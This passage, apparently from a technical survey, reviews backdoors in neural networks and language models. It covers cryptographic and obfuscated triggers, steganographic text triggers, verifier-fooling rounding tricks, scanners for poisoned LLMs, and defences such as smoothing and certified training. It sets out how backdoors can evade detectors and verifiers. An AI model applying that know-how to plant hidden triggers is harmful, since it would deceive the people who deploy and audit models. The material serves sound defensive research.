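As already noted for large pre-trained models, a proof of undetectability has to specify how honest weights are distributed, and nobody can write down that distribution for an ordinarily trained network. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) calls this an open problem. Some researchers have therefore changed what counts as an honest model, while others have settled for a conjecture or for a weaker property than undetectability.

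### Obfuscating honest models too

In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) assume that honest companies scramble every model before they deliver it. The scrambling method is indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), applied to circuits, which are programs made of simple logic gates. It preserves a circuit's output on every input, and if two circuits of equal size compute the same function, their scrambled versions are computationally indistinguishable. For example, one circuit might compute (a + b)² and the other a² + 2ab + b². Once both have been padded to the same size and obfuscated, nobody can efficiently work out which formula the programmer started from.

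An honest company trains a network by any method, converts it into a circuit, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back into a network. Rounding during the conversions changes the outputs slightly. Snoogle follows the same steps but inserts a trigger into the circuit just before obfuscating it.

Snoogle picks a secret seed, runs a pseudorandom generator on it, and stores the output, a string r, in the circuit. The circuit reads a seed and a signature from the low-order bits of the input. If the generator turns that seed into r and the signature is valid for the high-order bits of the input, the circuit outputs an answer that Snoogle chose in advance. Otherwise it outputs the original network's answer.

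iO does not hide this trigger by itself, because the honest and backdoored circuits disagree on triggered inputs. The proof introduces an intermediate circuit that makes the same checks but contains a truly random r. Suppose that the seed has 128 bits and r has 256:

1. The generator can produce at most 2^128 of the 2^256 possible strings, so the probability that any seed produces a random r is at most 2^(−128). If none does, the intermediate circuit agrees with the honest one on every input, and iO makes their obfuscated versions indistinguishable.
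2. The intermediate circuit differs from Snoogle's only in the choice of r. Anyone who could tell these two apart could also tell the generator's output from random bits, which a secure generator rules out.

A tester therefore cannot tell Snoogle's model from one without a backdoor, or even determine whether any input can pass the check. The signature makes the backdoor non-replicable. Without the signature, a customer who bought one edited application could copy the seed into other applications.

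Kalavasis and colleagues prove that if one-way functions and iO exist, Snoogle can backdoor any training method that ends with obfuscation. For any ε above zero, Snoogle can make the trigger change each input coordinate by at most ε and bring the output within ε of the chosen answer. The backdoor is non-replicable and undetectable with white-box access. Each of the two kinds of backdoor from 2022 lacks one of these properties, because an inspector can see the signature backdoor in the code and a customer can copy the key of the cosine backdoor.

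The theorem applies only if honest models are also obfuscated, because an obfuscated network looks nothing like an ordinary one. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that companies have legitimate reasons to obfuscate, since weights can reveal trade secrets and training data. But the bank could refuse obfuscated models, and the theorem would then not show that Snoogle can hide a backdoor.

The construction also requires too much computation to be practical for now. Cryptographers have candidate methods for iO whose running time is polynomial in the number of gates, but a polynomial can still be far too large. ResNet-18, a small image classifier, does over a billion multiplications for each photograph. Each multiplication takes on the order of a thousand gates or more, so the circuit has at least a trillion gates before obfuscation. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* describes iO as impractical,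 and Kalavasis and colleagues call their own constructions purely theoretical. They leave open whether informal ways of scrambling code, which need less computation, could make the attack practical.

### Triggers in text

Kalavasis and colleagues also give a version for language models. Text has no low-order bits to hide a seed in, so they assume a steganographic function, which hides a binary code in a prompt without changing its apparent meaning. In their example, the standard spelling of a word stands for 0 and a common typo for 1. At one bit per word, a 128-bit seed would take 128 words, about half of them misspelt, and they do not build a less conspicuous function.

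The delivered model contains an honest language model and a malicious one, and a prompt with the right seed activates the malicious one. This version has no signature, because it is unclear which part of a prompt a signature should cover. Anyone who sees a triggered prompt and knows the encoding can therefore reuse the seed.

In *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (2024), Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues built a backdoor without obfuscation in a transformer, the type of network behind most large language models. According to Eggen and colleagues, they put cryptographic functions directly into the weights, using modules compiled from a program instead of learned from data. The backdoor is unelicitable, which means that no efficient tester can find an input that triggers it, even with access to all the weights. It is not fully white-box undetectable, so an inspector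 may notice it. The password technique has the same properties, since an inspector can read the stored value but cannot find an input that matches it.

The limit on efficient certifiers does not apply to such a backdoor. A certifier could reject any model that contains such a circuit without seeing the model fail, but it would have to recognise the circuit among millions or billions of learned weights, most of which nobody can explain either. A proof that testers cannot elicit the trigger does not establish how hard the circuit is to recognise.

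### A signature checker beside an image classifier

*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* implements the signature backdoor with ResNet-18. A decoder extracts a message and a signature from the lowest-order bits of certain pixels, and a checker verifies the signature. If it is valid, the backdoor changes the classifier's answer to a wrong one. The honest baseline is the same classifier without the checker, and the guarantee of undetectability covers only black-box access.

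On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, valid signatures reduced accuracy from 92.3% to 0.8%. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in a thousand categories, accuracy fell from 80.1% to 1.0%. If the signature was even one pixel out of place, the classifier worked normally. The experiments used two signature schemes, Ed25519 and Dilithium2, the second of which is designed to resist quantum computers. A Dilithium2 signature takes 2,420 bytes, which is too large to fit in the low-order bits of a CIFAR-10 picture.

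Decoding a Dilithium2 signature from an ImageNet photograph took up to 25.8 times as long as classifying the photograph with ResNet-18. The model has to attempt this decoding on every input, because any input might carry a signature. A tester who times the model might therefore notice the backdoor. This is consistent with the black-box theorem, which covers the model's outputs but not the time they take. The paper suggests running the decoding in parallel to reduce the delay.

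### Hiding a sparse direction under noise

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* goes further and proves a white-box result for deep image classifiers. These networks have an encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, followed by layers that use the list to choose a category. The attack leaves the encoder unchanged. In the later layers, it adds Gaussian noise in all directions to the weights of some neurons, along with a component in a secret direction that is zero in most coordinates. The trigger is a faint pattern that pushes the encoder's output along the secret direction, which makes the altered layers choose the attacker's category.

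The backdoored network is compared with a baseline, which is the original network with the noise but without the secret component. Telling the two apart is a case of sparse principal component analysis, the same problem that the random ReLU backdoor relies on to stay hidden. If that problem is as hard as researchers believe, every efficient tester's advantage approaches zero as the layers get wider. The proof does not show that the advantage is negligible in the cryptographic sense.

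The paper argues that this baseline is fair because, under its assumptions, the noise leaves the network's answers unchanged on nearly all ordinary inputs. A noisy copy of a clean network is therefore still clean, and a sound detector should accept it. In the experiments, noisy and original networks agreed on between 97.2% and almost 100% of pictures. Eggen and colleagues object that weights with added noise do not follow a distribution that training naturally produces.

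If honest suppliers do not add noise, the bank can reject every model that contains it without turning away an honest supplier's model. The bank would then treat the backdoored and baseline models alike, as the theorem requires, and still keep the backdoor out. The proof does not address whether anyone can recognise the noise in trained weights.

The experiments used the data sets CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers) and GTSRB (traffic signs). The networks were a simple convolutional network (ConvNet), ResNet-18 and a vision transformer (ViT). The table gives averages over ten runs. Attack success is the share of triggered pictures that the network put in the attacker's category. The last column gives the largest advantage that any of three published detectors had in telling ten backdoored networks from ten baseline ones.

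| Data set | Network | Original accuracy | Backdoored accuracy | Attack success | Best detector advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2% | 74.1% | 99.5% | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% | 0.10 |
| SVHN | ConvNet | 91.1% | 85.2% | 75.5% | 0.20 |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% | 0.50 |
| SVHN | ViT | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 0.20 |
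| GTSRB | ConvNet | 88.7% | 80.8% | 75.0% | 0.10 |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% | 0.20 |
| GTSRB | ViT | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% | 0.50 |

The average advantage over all detectors and settings was 0.12, which is no better than guessing. Because the paper counts a difference in either direction as an advantage, a detector that flagged 30% of networks at random would average an advantage of about 0.16 with so few networks.

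Measuring accuracy works better, at least for some networks. The baseline ResNet-18 networks averaged 94.3% on house numbers with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, while the backdoored ones averaged 85.2% with a standard deviation of 5.2. It follows that at least seven of the ten backdoored networks scored below 93% and none of the baseline ones did, so a cut-off at 93% would have had an advantage of at least 0.7.

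The loss of accuracy in the backdoored ResNet-18 networks does not contradict the theorem, which describes what happens as the layers grow without limit. But it shows that these networks, at the tested size, can be distinguished from the paper's own baseline. A bank might still miss the loss if it did not know how accurate an honest network would be. The vision transformers lost at most 1.4 points, so their accuracy is a much weaker sign of a backdoor.

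Retraining the last layers on a small sample of clean pictures quickly restored most of the lost accuracy, but its effect on the backdoor varied. After 20 passes, attack success for ConvNet was still above 99% on CIFAR-10 but had fallen from 75.0% to 4.9% on traffic signs.

### Using a direction the network already has

Any network that can tell two categories apart has some direction in its internal representation that leads from one to the other. Eggen and colleagues use this direction instead of hiding a random one. They strengthen it in the weights near the output, then search for a faint pattern that moves a picture along it. The finished network has the same architecture as a clean one.

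The experiments tested ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images, with sixteen combinations of network and categories. The trigger moved 85% to 100% of pictures into the attacker's category. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by up to nine percentage points for ResNet-18 and three for the vision transformer, though in several cases it did not fall.

The same triggers often fooled the clean networks too, succeeding on more than half of the pictures in nine of the sixteen cases. When the goal was to make the vision transformer mistake cars for trucks, planting the backdoor raised the success rate only from 91% to 95%. In a case involving two types of blood cell, it raised the rate from 0% to 89%. The backdoor therefore gives its owner a large advantage over an ordinary adversarial example in some cases and almost none in others.

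Neural Cleanse, a detector that looks for unusually small triggers, missed the backdoor in all sixteen cases. SmoothInv, which tries to reconstruct the trigger, did not reliably single out the attacker's category. Eggen and colleagues only conjecture that no practical test can detect the backdoor, and they assume that the tester has no clean model for comparison. The proof for the 2022 ReLU backdoor relies on a random direction that the tester does not know, but here the tester can estimate the direction from the categories. The tester still cannot easily decide whether honest training would have produced weights that vary as much along that direction, because doing so requires the distribution of honest weights, which is missing.

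### Ordinary backdoors in language models leave traces

Most backdoors that researchers study in language models don't use cryptography. They come from training on poisoned data, which often leaves evidence behind.

In 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner called *Trigger in the Haystack*, which uses language models' tendency to memorise training text. It has a model generate text, looks for recurring phrases, and ranks them as possible triggers by their effect on the model's output and attention patterns. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

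Used as a certifier, the scanner would have accepted all the clean models and 12% of the backdoored ones, so most of these backdoors were detectable. But 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. The formula for clean runs gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 21% on the true rate. The scanner also has no formal guarantee and may miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

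A later test suggests that some models reveal much less. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 short texts, without a prompt, from a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter, and only one had anything to do with the backdoor. At that rate, a scanner would need about 1,500 texts for a 95% chance of getting even one relevant text, and it needs several to recognise a recurring phrase. The test checked the scanner's premise on a single backdoor and did not run the full scanner. The paper's own method, which compares the model's internal activity with that of a second model, made the one relevant text stand out.

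A trigger can also be found without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) ranks every token, or word fragment, in the model's vocabulary by a statistic computed from the weights. For all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small language models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. The method still found 12 of 14 when the attacker had left the layers used to compute the statistic untouched, and 10 of 12 when the attacker had retrained those layers on clean data.

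These counts cover only backdoored models. A ranking puts some token first even for a clean model, so a certifier would also need to know how high the top token scores in clean models. When the attacker trained the model specifically to defeat the statistic, Khilar did not recover the trigger for either of the two backdoors tested. The attack still worked every time, and accuracy did not change. The trigger no longer ranked first overall, but it still did in some part of each network, so some evidence remained.

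Poisoning can also have side effects. *ToxScreen* (2026) introduced a test bed of roughly 800 backdoored language models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, for scoring defences on whether they recover the trigger. Some of these models scored very differently on truthfulness tests after poisoning, and the models became easier to jailbreak even without the trigger.

Other studies have traced how triggers work inside a model. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examined language-switching triggers planted during the initial training of models with 1 billion, 8 billion and 24 billion parameters. The models detected the trigger within the first quarter of their layers, then relied largely on the same components that normally control the output language. An inspector searching for a separate backdoor circuit could therefore miss the backdoor. *Language-Switching Triggers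 Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found that the signal in the middle layers does not resemble the model's usual representation of language. Simple classifiers that read those layers still identified the text as English, so a defence that checked them for signs of another language would fail.

Detecting a triggered response as it begins may be easier than finding the trigger beforehand. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites simple classifiers that read the internal activity of models trained to misbehave when triggered. Given one case in which the model was about to misbehave and one in which it was not, the classifiers scored the first higher more than 99% of the time. Some worked without any examples of the trigger. But such a classifier can raise an alarm only once a triggered input arrives, so it cannot certify a model in advance.

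### What nobody has shown for frontier models

None of this work demonstrates a white-box undetectable backdoor in a trained language model of any size. Kalavasis and colleagues prove a theorem for language models but do not implement it. The image classifiers in the experiments have fewer than about 100 million weights, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* leaves open whether its attack would work on text. Its trigger relies on many tiny changes to pixel values, and words cannot change by tiny amounts.

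The detectors are also unproven at this scale. Microsoft's scanner was tested on models of up to 14 billion parameters and Khilar's statistic on models with a few hundred million, while the largest models in *ToxScreen* have 70 billion. In each case, researchers planted the backdoors and knew which models contained them. A developer who scans a frontier model and finds nothing can't check the result this way, and can't infer from the detection rate for ordinary poisoning how often the scanner would miss a backdoor designed to evade it.

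## Can a formal proof about the weights rule a trigger out?

A scanner that finds no trigger may have missed one, whereas a mathematical proof that none exists would rule it out. If a standard conjecture in computer science is right, some trigger-free networks have no short proof of this kind, but an honest trainer can still build a network that has a short proof.

### Why absence is harder to prove than presence

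Running a model on an ordinary input and a nearby failing one is enough to prove that the failing input exists. A proof that no such input exists has to cover every input near the ordinary one, and there are far too many to list.

Logic formulas have the same asymmetry. Take five variables, each either true or false, and three conditions:

- x_1 is true, or x_3 is false, or x_4 is true
- x_2 is false, or x_3 is true, or x_5 is false
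- x_2 is true, or x_4 is false, or x_5 is true

The Alignment Research Center uses this example and counts 20 assignments out of 32 that satisfy all three conditions. One of them makes every variable true, which is quick to check. With 300 variables and thousands of conditions, a satisfying assignment is still quick to check. But if none exists, the obvious way to prove it is to go through all 2^300 assignments, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

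A yes-or-no question is in the class NP if every "yes" has a proof that is short and quick to check, where "short" means at most polynomial in the size of the question. It is in coNP if every "no" has such a proof. Whether a formula has a satisfying assignment is an NP question, and one can efficiently translate every other NP question into it. If every unsatisfiable formula had a short proof that it is unsatisfiable, every "no" to an NP question would have a short proof too, and NP would equal coNP. Most complexity theorists believe that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

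Neural networks have this problem too, because they can compute any logic formula. Suppose Snoogle builds a formula into the loan classifier, which then approves any application whose last digits encode a satisfying assignment. This classifier has a trigger exactly when the formula is satisfiable. If every trigger-free classifier had a short proof that it has no trigger, every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof that it is unsatisfiable. So if NP and coNP differ, some trigger-free networks have no such short proof, whatever proof system the bank accepts. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) cites a 2017 result by Katz and others that exact verification is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in NP.

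The conjecture is about the worst case, and many unsatisfiable formulas do have short proofs. For example, a formula might contain all eight possible conditions on the same three variables. Every assignment violates one of the eight, so listing those eight proves the formula unsatisfiable, even if it has a million other conditions.

### An exact verifier would forge signatures

A verifier is a program that takes a network, a region of inputs and a claim about the network's outputs on that region, and returns "true", "false" or "unknown". It is sound if the claim holds whenever it returns "true", complete if it returns "true" whenever the claim holds, and exact if it is both sound and complete.

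On the signature backdoor, an exact verifier has to decide whether any input in the region contains a valid signature. If it could do so efficiently for every region, anyone could use it to forge signatures. With Ed25519, for example, a forger can fix an application and the desired decision, and let only the 512 signature bits vary. Counting points on the curve shows that valid signatures exist for this application. The forger uses the verifier to check whether any of them begins with 0, then fixes the first bit as 0 if one does and as 1 otherwise. Repeating this for each remaining bit, with the earlier bits fixed, gives a valid signature after 512 checks. If the signature scheme is secure, an exact verifier must therefore be slow on this network.

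Confirming that a suspicious block is harmless can be just as hard. The obfuscation proof by Kalavasis and colleagues compares a network that stores the output of a pseudorandom generator with one that stores a truly random string. The first has a trigger, and revealing the seed proves it. The second has no trigger because almost certainly no seed produces its string, but we know of no general way to prove this briefly. An efficient exact verifier would distinguish the two networks and so break the generator.

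A verifier can be both fast and sound if it returns "unknown" in difficult cases. It would never certify a network with the signature backdoor, but would also fail to certify many honest networks. If a training method has a white-box undetectable backdoor, the inequality between c and s implies that a sound and efficient certifier working alone must fail to certify nearly every honest model the method produces.

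### A certificate from interval bounds

These limits apply to certifiers that receive no help from the trainer. An honest trainer can choose a network that is easy to analyse and deliver it with a proof. The proof may contain facts that the bank could not have found efficiently from the weights. The bank doesn't have to trust the trainer, because a sound checker never accepts a proof of a false claim.

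Some certificates are so simple that the bank can compute them itself once it has a suitable network. The most common method is interval bound propagation. Suppose the bank wants to know whether changing each coordinate of an application by at most ε can change the decision. The method calculates a lower and an upper bound for every number in the network, layer by layer. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W and adds b, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) states the rule in terms of the centre μ and radius r of each interval:

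- new centre = W·μ + b
- new radius = |W|·r

|W| is the matrix W with each entry replaced by its absolute value. The method applies ReLU to both ends of the interval, so −0.2 to 0.5 becomes 0 to 0.5.

Consider a tiny network that refuses a loan if the score S is positive:

- h_1 = ReLU(x_1 + x_2)
- h_2 = ReLU(x_1 − x_2)
- S = h_1 − h_2 − 0.4

The table follows one application through this network.

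| Quantity | Value | Bounds for ε = 0.1 | Bounds for ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x_1 | 1.0 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| x_2 | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| h_1 | 1.5 | 1.3 to 1.7 | 1.1 to 1.9 |
| h_2 | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| S | 0.6 | 0.2 to 1.0 | −0.2 to 1.4 |

For ε = 0.1 the score stays positive, so no edit of this size turns the refusal into an approval, regardless of who trained the network or what secrets they kept. For ε = 0.2 the lower bound is negative and the verifier returns "unknown". The refusal is still safe, because S equals 2·x_2 − 0.4 in this region, which is at least 0.2. The interval method's lower bound is too low because it combines the smallest h_1 with the largest h_2, and no single application produces both.

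Tighter methods track how the quantities depend on the inputs. Exact methods can also split the problem by whether each ReLU is on or off, which may produce 2^k cases for k undecided ReLUs. For networks with several categories, the verifier bounds the difference between the right category's score and each other category's score, as *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) explains.

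A Lipschitz bound uses a single number L such that moving the input by a distance t changes the score by at most L·t. In the example, each of the two layers stretches Euclidean distances by at most a factor of √2, so L = 2 is valid. A score of 0.6 therefore cannot change sign within a distance of 0.3.

Each of these certificates covers one application and the edits within ε of it. To bound the failure rate, the bank can draw random applications from its test distribution and check that the model decides each one correctly and that the interval bound certifies it. If 299 in a row pass, the bank can say with 95% confidence that, for at least 99% of applications from that distribution, the model decides correctly and no edit within ε changes the decision. Unlike a clean run of ordinary tests, this result covers edits within ε made with a backdoor key. But Snoogle's customers are not a random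 sample, and their applications may fall in the remaining 1%.

The certificate also covers only edits up to the stated size. In the photograph version of the signature backdoor, each colour value changes by at most one level, or 1/255 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a certificate for ε = 1/255 would rule it out. The cosine backdoor typically changes each coordinate it alters by about 2, far more than such a certificate covers.

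### What certified training costs

Interval bounds take little computation. Each layer needs two matrix products instead of one, and *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) puts the computation for interval versions of standard matrix operations at no more than four times that of the ordinary versions.

In ordinary networks, however, the intervals become too wide to be useful. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and standard random starting weights, the radius grows about 36-fold, and the ReLU that follows halves it on average. After ten such layers, it has grown more than a trillion-fold. Certified training therefore adds the bounds to the quantity that training minimises, so that the network learns weights that keep the intervals narrow. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* describes interval bounds as the core of all recent leading methods. Keeping the intervals narrow restricts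 what the network can learn, which usually reduces its accuracy on ordinary inputs.

Certified training also limits the choice of architecture. According to *Position* (2025), these techniques were heavily limited in the networks they could handle until very recently, and only recent work has gone beyond ReLU. Even research on verification often uses small networks. Szász and colleagues (2025) used one that classifies handwritten digits and has about 166,000 weights, while large language models have billions. For a language model, the bank would also have to decide which prompts count as close to each other, since replacing a word is not the same as changing a number by at most ε.

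### Are undetectable backdoors a roadblock to certifying robustness?

The roadblock that Goldwasser and colleagues describe applies only to training methods that have an undetectable backdoor, and whether a method has one depends partly on what the certifier can access. The table covers an efficient certifier that works alone and never accepts a model with a backdoor of the relevant size.

| Access | Honest training method | Can the certifier accept most honest models? |
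|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Any | No, if one-way functions exist |
| White-box | Random cosine features | No, if the lattice problems are hard |
| White-box | Any method followed by obfuscation | No, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |
| White-box | Adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to cause errors | Nobody knows |
| White-box | Certified training whose models usually pass the interval check | Yes, for edits within ε |

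With black-box access, the roadblock affects even certified training, because Snoogle can attach a signature check to a certified network.

With white-box access, backdoors are detectable under certified training because, as with linear classifiers, an efficient check separates honest models from backdoored ones. The interval check certifies most ordinary applications on an honestly trained model. It certifies none if the model has a backdoor that works on every ordinary application with edits within ε, because the certificate would be false. If Snoogle attached a signature check to the network, the intervals would have to include the case where the signature check accepts, so the certificate would fail.

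This is consistent with Goldwasser and colleagues' result that the cosine backdoor works even when the output weights come from a method for training certifiably robust linear models. That method certifies robustness only to small changes in the features, and the key makes a large change by reversing the sign of every feature. A certificate about the input must also cover the cosine layer, where interval bounds are of little use. With 64 input coordinates, changing each by 0.01 can shift the angle inside a typical cosine by half a turn in either direction. The bounds then allow the feature to take any value from −1 to 1, in both honest and backdoored networks.

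### When the proof and the computer use different arithmetic

A proof about a network usually treats its weights and outputs as exact real numbers, but computers round them. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that rounding can invalidate results from the complete verifier MIPVerify. The following year, in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori and colleagues designed a backdoored network. According to Szász and colleagues, it exploits rounding errors in the verifier's own optimisation software. They tested the network on eight verifier configurations, and it fooled three.

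Careful arithmetic inside the verifier fixes that problem, but Szász and colleagues identified another. A verifier's result can be correct for the network computed in exact arithmetic but wrong for the network as it runs, because the computer rounds. For example, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 is exactly 1. A computer working from left to right in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds 2^24 + 1 down to 2^24 and gets 0, while in 64-bit arithmetic it gets 1. The order also matters, since subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1 in both formats.

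Szász and colleagues built neurons that compute such sums and used them to switch a digit classifier to wrong answers. One of their networks was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, running on a graphics processor, was 0.11% accurate when given one image at a time and 98.11% accurate when given ten, because the batch size changed the order of the additions.

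They then tested ten configurations of eight leading verifiers on 100 images. All ten caught the backdoor that depended on batch size but missed the one that depended on precision, certifying images that the network would misclassify in the other format. All ten also missed a harder backdoor based on the order of addition, although it did not activate in any of the environments tested.

The bank could expose the 32-bit backdoor by testing the network on the computers it will use, since nearly every answer would be wrong. Such testing would not help if the sum switched on a signature check instead. The proof would cover the exact network, in which the check is off, but the deployed network would contain a trigger that no efficient test can find.

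To close the gap, the verifier has to model the arithmetic of the deployed system. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds are sound for a deterministic system if they follow its precision, rounding and order of operations. Many systems vary the order from run to run, so the bounds must cover the order that gives the most extreme result. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding this order is NP-hard, and they do not offer a verifier that solves the problem. Fixed-point arithmetic, which uses a set number of digits after the point, is more promising because its rounding errors are easier to bound.

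### Estimating failures without a proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) looks for good estimates instead of proofs. Suppose a function with N possible inputs is equally likely to have one bad input or none, and nobody can efficiently tell which. ARC considers 1/(2N) a reasonable estimate of its failure rate. ARC's *Competing with sampling* proposes to estimate failure rates from a network's weights and an "explanation", a formal description of the network's structure that a second algorithm builds as it monitors the training. ARC hopes that this will take about as much computation as the training. The estimator does not check the explanation, so the bank could not safely accept an explanation from Snoogle as a certificate.

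The Alignment Research Center (ARC) concedes that the finished weights may not be enough to find a planted backdoor. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at ARC writes that obfuscated weights could make standard analysis hopeless in the worst case, which is why the plan depends on watching the training. ARC also notes that a defender with the attacker's secret key could easily recognise the backdoor in ARC's own obfuscated construction. In the bank's case, Snoogle controls both the training record and the key. The method is also at an early stage. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports estimates that beat sampling, but only for wide networks with random weights, before any training. *Where did D go?* also objects that an attacker may know the deployment environment better than the defender and use a signal that the defender never thought to test.

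## Can the harm be prevented without detecting the backdoor?

The bank can use Snoogle's model safely without learning whether it has a backdoor if the correct answers follow a simple enough mathematical rule. Nobody has a method that does this for ordinary deep networks. Fine-tuning can leave a backdoor intact, and adding noise to the inputs reliably stops only triggers that change the input slightly.

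### Why fine-tuning may change nothing

Fine-tuning trains a model further on the bank's own data. For each weight, gradient descent computes how fast the error on the training examples would change if the weight changed slightly, then moves the weight in the direction that reduces the error. These rates make up the gradient, and if they are all zero, no weight moves.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that Snoogle can give any network of threshold units a gradient that is always zero. A threshold unit outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a set level, and 0 otherwise. Snoogle puts three copies of the network side by side, gives them the same input, and adds a final unit that takes a majority vote. If the copies output v_1, v_2 and v_3, the final unit outputs 1 when

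1·v_1 + 1·v_2 + 1·v_3 ≥ 3/2

The copies always agree, so the sum is either 0 or 3. Changing one weight inside a copy can change only that copy's vote, and the other two outvote it. In the final unit, the threshold can take any value between 0 and 3, or any one of the three coefficients can take any value above −1/2, without affecting the result. No small change to a single weight alters the output, so the gradient is zero for every input and every measure of error. The new network has one extra layer and is about three times as large. It computes the same function as before, including the backdoor, and gradient descent cannot change it.

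A careful bank would notice this trick. Anyone who reads the weights can see the three copies, and fine-tuning that changes no weights is suspicious. Threshold units are also unusual in modern networks because gradient descent cannot train them. Most natural versions of the signature backdoor survive fine-tuning without the three copies, but Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether their white-box undetectable backdoors can do so.

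The bank could instead train a new network from scratch to imitate Snoogle's answers on ordinary applications. This removes the signature backdoor, because ordinary applications practically never contain a valid signature, so the new network learns from the same answers that the honest classifier would have given. But the bank hired Snoogle to avoid training a network, and the new one may have adversarial examples of its own.

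### Averaging over noise

Another approach leaves the weights alone and changes how the bank uses the model. For each application, the bank makes many copies with random noise added, runs the model on all of them and averages the scores. Researchers call this randomised smoothing. If h is the original model, the smoothed model is

h̃(x) = the average of h(x + t)

where t is normal noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. For a model whose scores lie between −1 and 1, Goldwasser and colleagues prove two guarantees:

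- **Robustness:** |h̃(x) − h̃(y)| ≤ (e√2/σ)·‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y.
- **Accuracy:** the average error of h̃ exceeds that of h by at most 2Lσ√d.

The robustness guarantee is a Lipschitz bound that depends on the noise instead of the weights, so it holds however maliciously Snoogle designed h. The Lipschitz constant is e√2/σ, or about 3.84/σ, so moving an input by σ/16 changes the smoothed score by less than a quarter.

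The accuracy guarantee assumes that the correct answer changes by at most L·r when the input moves by a distance r, and that ordinary inputs are spread evenly over a region of finite volume. The bank can measure the smoothed model's accuracy on held-out applications instead of relying on these assumptions. Smoothing also takes fairly little compute, because about 740 noisy copies are enough to estimate the average to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, however many coordinates the input has.

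Strong noise destroys useful information along with the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues give an example in which h has an average error of ε and L is at most d^(−3/4). Setting σ = ε·d^(1/4) keeps the smoothed model's error below 3ε, and an attacker must flip a number of bits proportional to √d to change the model's score substantially. However, the constants are so unfavourable that, for ε = 1%, the input must have more than five trillion bits before the guarantee covers even one flipped bit.

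In practice, much weaker noise stops the basic signature backdoor, since changing one bit of a signature makes it invalid. But Goldwasser and colleagues point out that Snoogle can protect the signature with an error-correcting code, which spreads it over more of the input so that the model can correct the errors. More generally, a trainer who knows σ can build a backdoor that changes the input by more than the noise can cover.

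In the cosine backdoor, for example, averaging a cosine feature over the noise multiplies it by about e^(−2π²σ²d). With 64 coordinates and σ = 0.1, about three millionths of each feature remains. The key still reverses every feature, so the noise weakens the original score and the reversed one equally. The model becomes useless long before the noise is as large as the key.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes another way around smoothing. Smoothing ensures that nearby inputs get similar scores, but not that the scores are right. If Snoogle wants to favour one applicant, it can make the model give the wrong answer on that person's application and on every input near it, so that all the noisy copies agree on the wrong answer. Accuracy tests do not reveal this because the affected region contains a tiny share of ordinary applications.

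Smoothing's guarantee also depends on the noise having the distribution the bank assumes. If the noise were half as strong as the bank believed, for instance, the true limit on how much the score can change would be twice the stated one. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, constructed two attacks that replace the noise distribution by tampering with the random-number generator. NIST's official tests for random-number generators, run at their default settings, missed both attacks.

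### Asking about random inputs instead

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues propose a defence in which the bank runs the model on random inputs, never on the application in question. The correct answers for those inputs together determine the answer the bank needs. The idea comes from program self-correction, a 1980s technique for getting reliable answers from a program that sometimes makes mistakes. Removing a backdoor this way is like washing one's hands, according to Or Zamir, who coauthored the 2022 paper, because washing gets rid of germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

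The simplest case is a task that is linear over bits. Each input x is a string of bits, and the correct answer f(x) is the parity of some fixed selection of them. Add two strings position by position, with 1 + 1 = 0. Then f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r) for any string r, so

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

To classify x, the bank draws a random r and computes h(x + r) − h(r). Suppose the correct answer is the parity of the first and third bits, x is 1011 and r is 0110. Then x + r is 1101. The correct answers for x + r and r are both 1, so their difference is 0, which is the correct answer for x.

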